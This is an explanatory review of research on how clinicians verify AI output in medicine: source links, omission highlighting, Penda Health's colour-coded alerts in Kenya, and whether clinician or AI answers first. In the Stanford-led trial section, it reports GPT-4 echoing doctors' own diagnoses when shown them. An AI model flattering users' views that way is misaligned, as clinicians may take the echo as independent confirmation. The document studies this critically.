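The software compares two lists of numbers by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them if each is drawn as an arrow. It multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the results and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software takes the sentence with the highest score as the source. It classes the summary sentence as "verified" if that score is at least 0.70 and as "unverified" if it is lower.

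Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the summary sentence "The patient has chest pain" has the embedding (4, 3) and the note contains two sentences.

| Sentence in the note | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the summary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Patient denies chest pain" | (3, 4) | (4×3 + 3×4) ÷ (5×5) = 0.96 |
| "Takes aspirin daily" | (0, 5) | (4×0 + 3×5) ÷ (5×5) = 0.60 |

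The software would link the summary to "Patient denies chest pain" and class its sentence as verified, although the note says the opposite.

### When the link works but the claim is wrong

The numbers in the example are made up, but embeddings often do score a statement and its denial as very similar, because the two share a topic and most of their words. Parambath and colleagues chose the 0.70 threshold through internal clinical review, did not formally validate it, and give no error rate for the matches.

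A clinician who clicked on the chest pain sentence would see the word "denies" straight away, so the link would still be useful. But if the screen displayed "verified", the clinician might not click. The tested version probably did not display this label, since participants liked its lack of permanent confidence markers. A vendor that put a green tick beside every "verified" sentence, however, would be adding a confidence signal based on similar wording. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians abandoned correct answers when a citation seemed to support the AI, which suggests that some clinicians would trust the tick.

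Low scores can be misleading too, because the software did not expand abbreviations. "Heart attack" in a summary might match poorly with "MI" in a note. The software also highlighted only one source sentence, even when the summary combined several. If a summary said that a patient started a drug and later stopped it, the highlighted text might mention only the start.

Scout, a record assistant built at Duke University's health system, answers clinicians' questions about a patient's chart. It keeps the identifier of each item it retrieves and attaches it to the claims in the answer, so its links lead to material the system retrieved rather than to a match found afterwards. Clicking a citation opens an "evidence card" with the original text or data. A linked claim can still be wrong. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, checked 187 claims by hand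 and found six unsupported. Two of the six were true but lacked a proper citation. The others included outdated information that a more recent note contradicted. A link to the older note would appear to confirm such a claim.

Calculations cause a different problem, because a link can take the reader to the doses but the reader still has to redo the sum. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scout sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes spotted the mistake. The Duke team found the error before clinical use and instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses.

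In ambient scribes, a link usually leads to the transcript of the visit. If speech recognition has turned pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, the transcript contains the same mistake, and the clinician would need the recording or their own memory to correct it.

### Finding what the summary left out

If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, there is no sentence about it to click, so the clinician has to start from the record to find the omission.

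Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, present a tool that works in this direction. A language model rates the importance of each source sentence and whether the summary covers it, and the tool highlights sentences that seem both important and missing. The researchers used labelled examples to set the cut-offs, aiming to leave at most 15% of omissions unhighlighted on average.

Meeting that target can require a lot of highlighting. The tool marked 29% of the sentences in conversations between doctors and patients, but 62% and 66% in two sets of hospital records. A clinician who read everything it marked in a long hospital record would reread most of the original.

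In a preliminary study of 75 reviews by three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, the clinicians themselves identified 50.4% of omissions without the tool and 60.3% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper also reports 79.0% for reviews with the tool, which appears to include omissions that the tool highlighted but the clinicians did not identify.

### Clinicians' opinions of "click to inspect"

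Parambath and colleagues tested their interface with 46 participants, from medical students to fully qualified doctors, in half-hour video calls. The participants read AI summaries of two invented patient charts, one covering an emergency visit for an ankle injury and the other several years of outpatient care. They then filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100. The mean score was 86.25, and 22 of the 46 were keen to recommend the interface. One participant said that seeing the exact line in the note made the summary easier to trust.

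These are opinions about convenience and trust. The study did not measure how long checking took or whether participants caught errors, and Parambath and colleagues state that it can't show whether the links help clinicians find mistakes. The MedStar physicians also gave good ratings to AI drafts whose errors they mostly missed. If links make a summary easier to trust, clinicians might check it less.

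Participants didn't use a competing design in the study, so those who preferred the links to ordinary citations were relying on past experience. The paper came out in September 2026, but the tests ran from November 2023 to January 2024, and clinicians have since had much more practice with AI summaries. Parambath and colleagues may also have a commercial interest, since two of the three work at Abstractive Health, a company in this field.

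### The Scout trial at Duke

Gao and colleagues' trial of Scout measured participants' performance as well as their opinions. It included 20 clinicians and other staff from seven specialties. Each worked through ten patient charts, five with Scout and five with the record alone, starting with one or the other at random. In the cancer task, participants prepared a patient's case for a meeting of specialists by filling in the tumour's type and stage, and past treatments with their dates. In the kidney task, they described what had changed since the patient's last visit.

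Participants timed themselves and stopped when they were comfortable passing on the result. When using Scout, they were supposed to verify their work in Scout or the record, but were not told how many claims to check. Senior physicians scored the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing how the participant had produced it.

| Measure | Record alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Average time (geometric mean) | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
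| Accuracy | 8.08 | 8.28 |
| Completeness | 7.39 | 8.23 |
| Relevance | 8.50 | 8.55 |

Scout cut the time by 37.6%. Accuracy differed by 0.20 points (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61), which rules out a loss greater than the half-point limit the researchers had set in advance. The gain in completeness was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that Scout as a whole saves time on such tasks without making the results worse. It does not show how much the citations contributed, because no group used Scout without them. Most of the time saved probably came from Scout searching the chart. The scores are also for the finished work, so they reflect both Scout's accuracy and any corrections participants made. If Scout's answers were already good, participants could have ignored every citation and still scored well.

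Participants rated their own performance about five points worse on a 100-point scale when they used Scout, although the physicians who scored the work did not find it worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel less sure of information they did not look up themselves, even when it comes with citations. This doubt could be useful if it leads people to check more, but the trial did not record how many citations participants opened.

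To isolate the links, a trial with planted errors could randomly assign clinicians to see no links, document-level citations or sentence-level links.

### Charts beside the draft

Another way to make checking easier is to show the evidence on the same page, without requiring a click. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, with reports on how well patients with long-term illnesses were following their treatment. The AI drafted each section from medication lists, readings from home devices and a short dialogue with the patient. The screen showed charts of the readings next to the sentences about them.

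Three physicians reviewed 24 reports. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and found one minor problem. On a scale where 5 meant the same as writing the report by hand, they rated the time saved at 4.79, which was not significantly different from 5. They rated the ease of finding information at 5.08, almost the same as for manual work, though Zhang and colleagues call this rating strong.

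The paper attributes the lack of time savings to an "accountability paradox", in which physicians feel bound to check everything, however accurate the AI is, because they remain responsible for the report. This is plausible, but the pilot did not test it. None of the 12 questionnaire topics concerned responsibility or liability, and the time result is a rating, not a measurement. The pilot also had no version without charts for comparison.

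Checking everything is desirable for a hospital that wants to catch errors, even though it takes time. Scout may have saved time where this system did not because much of the work in Duke's tasks was finding information. A physician reviewing a short report about a patient's blood pressure has less to search for, so a convenient display can save less time.

### How often clinicians open source links

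Links can help only if clinicians use them, and there is little evidence from live use on how often they do. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 people at Duke used Scout for 80,465 tasks. The system logged each response with its citations, but Yeh and colleagues don't report how many evidence cards users opened. That count would be valuable, although opening a card doesn't prove that someone read it carefully.

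Stanford's record assistant, ChatEHR, went into wide use without citations. *Stanford Health Care trials AI tool for clinicians* (HTN, October 2025) reported that citations were still in development. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users had expected citations. The training video stressed the need to verify answers, but the monitoring described in the paper covers speed, errors and user ratings, not whether users checked the record.

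An automated check of 719 ChatEHR summaries found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. The true average may be lower, because when Duke used a similar check on Scout, 11 of the 17 claims it flagged turned out to be supported. Still, even one unsupported claim in a summary gives clinicians a reason to look at the sources.

The closest figures come from experiments. When physicians in Verma and colleagues' experiment had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, physicians reviewing complex cases opened 252 links to clinical notes in 87 chart reviews, or 2.9 per review. The average for each case ranged from 0.9 to 5.8. These physicians were writing their own summaries rather than checking an AI's, so the number could be quite different for AI drafts.

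If a summary has 20 statements and one is wrong, a clinician who opens three links at random has a 15% chance of opening the link for the incorrect statement. Participants in Parambath and colleagues' study preferred to check statements that were important or unexpected. That should improve the odds of catching a strange diagnosis, but it would help less with an error that looks routine.

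## Red alerts that clinicians must acknowledge in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its EHR includes AI Consult, which combines all three design choices: it runs checks by default, labels the results by colour, and requires clinicians to acknowledge the most serious warnings before they continue. The clinician writes the note and the AI checks it, the reverse of the arrangement in earlier sections.

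The results therefore help show whether alerts can get busy clinicians to reconsider what they have written, but not how often clinicians catch errors in AI drafts. Because some alerts are wrong, clinicians also have to judge AI output during real visits.

### From a button to an automatic check

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the tool. Most of its users are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. In version 1, introduced in February 2024, users pressed a button, chose a type of feedback and received written advice from a language model.

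Clinicians used version 1 in about 60% of visits. That is probably a late or peak figure, since Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits between February and October 2024. Their interviews suggest that use was not higher because some clinicians pressed the button only for complex or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. This is a poor way to find mistakes, because clinicians may feel sure about cases they have misjudged.

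Version 2 of AI Consult, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. It sends the note to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications) and moves on. This default carries less risk than pre-filling the note with an AI draft, because the clinician's own words stay in the record if they ignore AI Consult.

Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often already explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to change. The late timing of alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital may have reduced acceptance for a similar reason.

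### How the colours work

| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell that opens the advice | Nothing |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up with the problem and a recommendation | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

The colours rate the clinician's work, whereas the lights in the Lahore trial rated the AI's own advice. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can then proceed without changing anything, so it is not a hard stop. In one case, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old whose blood test also showed anaemia. The clinician added anaemia to the diagnosis after a red alert pointed it out.

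Penda's first design had only the red pop-up. Penda added the yellow bell because many useful suggestions did not justify an interruption, and the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

Penda's written instructions to GPT-4o define each alert colour and give examples, but set no numerical cut-off between red and yellow. Staff adjusted the instructions after watching the tool in use. They wanted missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, to trigger a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required much fuller notes than Penda's clinicians normally wrote, so Penda relaxed the rule.

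OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes another unhelpful trigger, a missing blood pressure reading for a child. Penda doesn't routinely measure children's blood pressure. A hospital elsewhere would need to adapt Penda's instructions, because the right threshold depends on what its clinicians usually measure and record.

Testing also showed that acknowledging a red alert could trigger another. If an alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was still writing the clinical notes, the software treated the click on that alert as a signal to check the current field, so it sent the unfinished notes to GPT-4o. If that check produced a red alert, acknowledging it started another check. The repeated pop-ups led to alert fatigue, so engineers stopped acknowledgments from triggering checks.

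### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff were co-authors. The reported total is 39,849 visits, although the paper's two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

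In the main study period, which began in March, Korom and colleagues found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that about 57% of visits without AI Consult had a treatment error, compared with about 49% of visits with it, so there were many errors for the tool to catch.

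The percentages are less precise than they look. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The physicians also judged care from the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than treatment. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

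Clinicians also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 in the control group. If AI Consult caused the whole difference, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, although AI Consult also reduced other kinds of error.

The share of visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. It stayed between 45% and 50% in the control group, where the software ran the same checks but didn't show clinicians the results. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. That is plausible, but clinicians could also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Both probably happened, and a count of red alerts can't show how much each contributed.

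### Unresolved alerts before and after coaching

Penda also tracked visits "left in red", in which the last check of at least one part of the visit was still red. At the start, this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts were resolving hardly any more of the problems than colleagues who never saw them. OpenAI says the clinicians who saw red alerts often ignored them because they did not realise how important the alerts were.

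In March, Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained it and coached others, and managers praised those who used it well. Each clinician also saw their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. The rate in the AI group fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at 40%.

The fall suggests, but does not establish, that compulsory acknowledgment achieved little until managers began paying attention to what clinicians did after acknowledging an alert. The tool was also working badly in February. Responses were slow when many clinicians used it at once, and red alerts did not always appear. Penda fixed these problems and revised the instructions to GPT-4o during the same period, so the fall can't be attributed to coaching alone. February was also not a fair test of acknowledgment, since clinicians can't acknowledge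 alerts that never appear.

One death in the AI group shows how serious this fault could be. The patient, an infant, came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them because the software was not yet recording acknowledgments.

Some red alerts are wrong, so ranking clinicians by their unresolved alerts could lead them to change a correct treatment to avoid a worse rate. By the end of the study, the clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red, but zero may not be the right target. Clinicians could sometimes clear a mistaken alert by adding an explanation to the note, but one complained that prescribing an injection still produced a red rating after they had documented that the patient was vomiting everything.

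### Patient outcomes in the 2026 trial

A second study, funded by the Gates Foundation, tested whether patients did better when clinicians used version 2. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the system. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

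Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure in the AI group were 0.77 times those in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, most likely because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's.

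The result is consistent with a modest benefit or none. The estimate ranges from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

The records did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the trial found no clear difference in several specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotic treatment, though some of those comparisons involved few patients. Improved treatment plans in the records are weaker evidence of better care than improved prescriptions would be, especially since the tool's alerts encourage clinicians to write fuller notes.

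Two features of the trial may have made the effect look smaller. The researchers added no incentives or enforcement to promote use, whereas Penda had used coaching in March. The trial also began in the same network only four days after the 2025 study ended. If the new random assignment was independent of the old one, about half of the control clinicians could have used AI Consult until the week before. Any habits they had learned from it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

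### What clinicians did with wrong alerts

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The table combines these ratings with what the clinicians did, using counts from a diagram by Agweyu and colleagues.

| Panel's view of the alert | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
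|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

These counts are the Kenyan studies' closest measure of how often clinicians caught AI errors. Clinicians rejected bad alerts more often than good ones, so they were not simply obeying the alerts. But they followed bad advice in full about as often as good advice. If only a complete rejection counts as catching the error, they caught 40%, not far above the one-third in the MedStar simulation. The true figure may be higher, because clinicians who partly followed a bad alert may have followed only the sound part. The estimate is also rough because there were only 42 bad alerts.

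Ignoring good advice was a much more common problem. The panel thought that only 18 of the 232 alert rejections (8%) were justified. In the hospital study of ordinary medication alerts described earlier, about 60% of overrides were appropriate. Penda's red alerts were evidently better targeted than most drug warnings, but clinicians still dismissed nearly a quarter of them. However, the panel had to read the AI's advice to judge it, and its members may themselves have been inclined to agree with a fluent recommendation.

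The results for version 1 appeared more worrying. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which the clinician had asked for detailed advice. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 of them (7.8%). Clinicians adopted this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42 (58% altogether), but acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. The paper concludes that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice.

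That gap may owe more to clinicians leaving their notes unchanged than to a preference for bad advice. An audit of the responses rated most harmful found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered. A clinician who then changed nothing would count as having followed harmful advice. Beneficial advice usually required a change, and clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of the visits. Even so, when the AI endorses a mistake, the clinician has one less chance to notice it.

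Some of the AI's errors came from a lack of local knowledge. It treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude, and this mistake could lead to unnecessary tests. It also expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", a mistake that is easy to spot.

### What a green tick can miss

AI Consult can also fail by showing no warning. Korom and colleagues compared the final colour it gave each visit with physicians' ratings of the same visit, including control-group visits, where nobody saw the colours.

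| Final colour for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Errors were about twice as common after red as after green, so the colours contain useful information. But the physicians judged that a third of the visits with a green tick for treatment still had a treatment error, so a clinician who took the tick as approval would often be wrong. The colours did not predict errors in the choice of tests, which occurred in about 30% of visits whatever the colour.

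Nobody tested whether clinicians checked their work less carefully after seeing the green tick. Penda added the tick to show that the check had finished, and a plain message such as "Check complete" would do that without seeming to approve the treatment.

### Separating the click from the rest of the tool

Neither study isolates the effect of forced acknowledgment, because both compared the whole tool with no tool. Clinicians in the AI groups received automatic checks, written advice and coloured labels together, and in the 2025 study they also received coaching and rankings. The 2026 trial's description of the display covers the three colours but not whether clinicians had to acknowledge red alerts. Comparing versions 1 and 2 of the tool doesn't isolate the effect either, because Penda changed the trigger, display and model instructions at once.

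In the 2025 study, diagnostic errors fell by 31.5% in visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis, about twice the reduction across all visits. Those visits also had more errors to correct, so the larger reduction is not clear evidence in favour of the compulsory pop-up. The same advice might have worked as well behind an optional red bell, as the passive alert did in the Philadelphia painkiller trial.

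Penda could test the effect of forced acknowledgment directly by randomly assigning clinicians to see red alerts either as compulsory pop-ups or as optional bells, with the same advice in both. Researchers would need to count both the errors clinicians corrected and the wrong alerts they accepted, because a pop-up that increased both might do little for patients.

A hospital could adapt the idea to AI drafts by having a second model compare each draft with the transcript and raise a red alert about a particular sentence. The clinician would then have a specific claim to check, although the second model might miss some of the first one's errors.

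The hospital would also need a much stricter threshold for red alerts than Penda's. In the hypothetical clinic with 50 serious errors in 1,000 drafts, red alerts on 35% of drafts would interrupt clinicians 350 times, at least 300 of them for drafts with no serious error.

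## Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

Whether the clinician or the AI goes first is also a default setting. In an AI-first workflow, the EHR shows AI output as soon as it is ready, so the clinician reads it before forming a view. In a clinician-first workflow, the software hides the output until the clinician has recorded a judgment. Ambient scribes and Epic's message drafts are AI-first. Starting a blank reply in Epic doesn't change the order, because the draft is already on the screen. Penda's AI Consult is clinician-first, since it comments on what the clinician has written.

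The argument for having the clinician go first is that it should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who has just written "stop tacrolimus" should be more likely to notice "Continue tacrolimus" in the AI's draft. Recording a judgment also takes more thought than clicking on a warning, though a hurried clinician could still type anything to get past the step.

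### An early experiment with photographs of meals

Much of the interest in this idea goes back to an experiment outside medicine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of meals. Some screens showed its advice immediately, with an explanation. On others, the advice appeared only after participants chose an answer, waited 30 seconds or clicked a button.

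| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after a step or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The step or delay recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. It made no difference to accuracy across all meals, which suggests that participants also rejected more correct advice. The three delaying designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than simply waiting.

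Participants rated the delaying designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. People who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so user ratings were a poor guide to safety, as in the MedStar simulation.

### The Stanford-led trial

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The AI-first group read the AI's five possible diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before giving their own answers. The clinician-first group answered using ordinary references such as PubMed, then gave the AI both the case and their answers. They read the AI's analysis of the case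 and its critique of their answers, then kept or revised those answers.

The clinician-first group's initial answers show how doctors did without AI.

| | Doctors | Cases | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 43 | 146 | 75% | n/a |
| Clinician-first | 43 | 146 | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI-first | 27 | 108 | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | n/a | 30 | 87% | n/a |

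Doctors did better with AI than without it, whether they or the AI went first. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). That result is less certain than the interval suggests, because the test treated all cases as independent even though each doctor completed several.

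Doctors who went before the AI took 57 seconds longer per case than those who went after it, but this difference could be due to chance. Six doctors in the clinician-first group had not followed the instructions. Excluding these doctors increased the difference to 92 seconds, which was statistically significant.

The AI alone outscored the unaided doctors by 12 points, so any workflow that moved their answers closer to the AI's would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues did not insert deliberate errors into the AI's output or measure how often doctors caught the errors it made. One doctor in the AI-first group did notice that the AI had described a patient as having a fever based on a temperature of 99.6 °F, which is below the usual threshold.

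The order also changed the AI's answers. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view, but these evidently did not keep its analysis independent. The researchers compared 29 cases from each group, covering two of the six patients. GPT-4's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them, and all three of a comparable doctor's diagnoses in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

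A doctor who goes first may therefore get their own answer back instead of a second opinion, and could take the agreement as confirmation. Software can avoid this by generating the AI's output before the doctor's answer reaches the model, then hiding it until the doctor has finished. An AI scribe that drafts only from the recording is already independent in this sense.

### When the AI is wrong

An older study supports having the clinician go first as a protection against the AI's errors. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. For findings that experts usually agree about, the clinician-first group was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, and the AI-first group 62%. When the AI was right, the clinician-first group was right 94% of the time and the AI-first group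 96%. The groups had only eight and 11 members, so these small gaps are uncertain. Both groups took almost the same average time per image.

The radiologists who went first almost never changed their minds, revising 70 of 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's output. That was about 5% of the judgments on which they and the AI disagreed. For them, going first was close to working without AI, which protected them from its mistakes but also kept them from benefiting from most of its help.

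A newer randomised experiment found no such protection. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but lowered its accuracy during the experiment from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

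Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not improve accuracy overall. When every recommendation was wrong, the clinician-first group classified 52.1% of recordings correctly, compared with 64.6% in the AI-first group. With 24 participants in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The clinician-first group's initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment, but as the AI got worse, their final answers became less accurate than their initial ones because participants replaced correct answers with the AI's wrong ones.

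They also lost confidence in their own initial answers, although those answers had not become less accurate. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. The final block is hard to interpret because the researchers also mismatched the sound and its visual display, and nearly half the participants had no professional experience.

Differences in confidence may explain why the two studies had different results. The veterinary radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and were doing their usual job. The people listening to heart sounds rated their own skill as average and had just read that the AI was 96% accurate. If so, going first protects clinicians who already trust their judgment but does little for trainees, who probably need the protection more.

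Other recent evidence is no more consistent. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested both orders on 82 difficult endocrinology cases. Five junior specialists who diagnosed first ultimately agreed with the AI more closely than three who saw its output from the start, the opposite of the dog X-ray result. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but the groups were very small, and those who diagnosed first worked through each case twice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs meant to make people think did not reduce the AI's influence on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

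Doctors can also think for themselves after seeing a recommendation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians six difficult cases and varied the form of the advice instead of its timing. Physicians who saw one recommended treatment made the best choice 56.3% of the time, although following the AI every time would have produced the best choice only 31.8% of the time. The rate was 47.9% with a list of options to consider and 42.9% with a list of options to avoid, even though the researchers had designed both lists to leave more of the reasoning to the physician. Unaided physicians made the best choice 47.1% of the time, and none of the three formats differed significantly from that.

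When the single recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a similar but better treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. This resembles good editing of a draft. They could do this because they had the patient's details in front of them and only two things to adjust, whereas a visit note contains dozens of statements.

### Students who wrote their own notes first

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar and colleagues, 2026), from Yale, is the only study here to test clinician-first order with an ambient scribe. All 104 first-year medical students took an examination in which they interviewed an actor playing a patient and then wrote a note. After submitting it, 47 volunteers received an AI scribe's note of the same interview and wrote a new version drawing on both. Raters who did not know which version they were reading scored ten sections from 0 to 100.

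| Section of the note | Student's own note | After seeing the AI note | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 69.1 | 59.6 | 0.05 |
| History of present illness | 87.5 | 87.8 | 0.86 |
| Past medical history | 88.6 | 87.5 | 0.34 |
| Medications | 91.1 | 88.7 | 0.67 |
| Adverse drug reactions | 90.8 | 86.5 | 0.17 |
| Social and family history | 92.3 | 90.4 | 0.14 |
| Review of systems | 79.4 | 77.3 | 0.80 |
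| Physical findings | 92.2 | 88.7 | 0.29 |
| Assessment | 79.3 | 78.7 | 0.97 |
| Plan of care | 81.9 | 76.6 | 0.26 |

Nine of the ten average scores fell, but only the drop for the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming) was too large to be easily explained by chance. Talwalkar and colleagues suggest that quality held up on the other measures because students had to form their own judgments before the AI's text could influence them. That may be true, but the study couldn't test it because no group started from the AI note. The students' own notes were also good to begin with, so they would have scored about the same if left almost unchanged. Talwalkar and colleagues call for trials that compare the two orders.

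The chief complaint result shows a limit of writing first. To be fully acceptable, a chief complaint had to say how long the symptom had lasted, and only 8 of the 47 AI notes did so in that section. The number of students with a fully acceptable chief complaint fell from 21 to 16 after they saw the AI notes. Some apparently copied the AI's shorter version even though they had already written an independent account of the visit, which they could have used to spot the omission.

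### Going first only where it matters

A doctor who writes a whole note before seeing the draft has already done the work the scribe was supposed to save, and still has to compare the two. Even a shorter step can take more time than the scribe saves. If going first added 57 to 92 seconds per visit, as it did per case in the Stanford-led trial, 20 visits would take an extra 19 to 31 minutes, while the scribe users in Kuhn's figures saved 16 minutes.

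Limiting the step to medication changes would take far less time. If 8 of a doctor's 20 daily visits involve a change, and entering something like "stop tacrolimus" before the draft appears takes ten seconds, the step adds 80 seconds a day. Often it would add no time, because the doctor has to update the medication list or write a prescription anyway and would just do it sooner. The Amsterdam scribe takes 15 to 60 seconds to produce a note, which is long enough for a short entry.

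The software could then compare the entry with the draft and highlight any contradiction, even if the doctor had forgotten the decision or skimmed the draft.

The veterinary study gives one reason to think that having the clinician go first may help less than expected. When the AI flagged a finding that needed urgent care, radiologists marked it as present 67% of the time in the AI-first group and 65% in the clinician-first group. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists in both groups put more effort into the urgent findings. If doctors already take the same care over medications, going first will help less there.

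However, most of these experiments asked clinicians to diagnose or choose a treatment, and the AI may well be more accurate than the clinician at such tasks. A visit note mostly records what happened and what the doctor decided. A doctor who stopped a drug ten minutes ago has no reason to defer to a draft that lists it as current, so AI drafts should affect recorded decisions less than the AI affected diagnoses in the heart-sound experiment. Nobody appears to have tested this.

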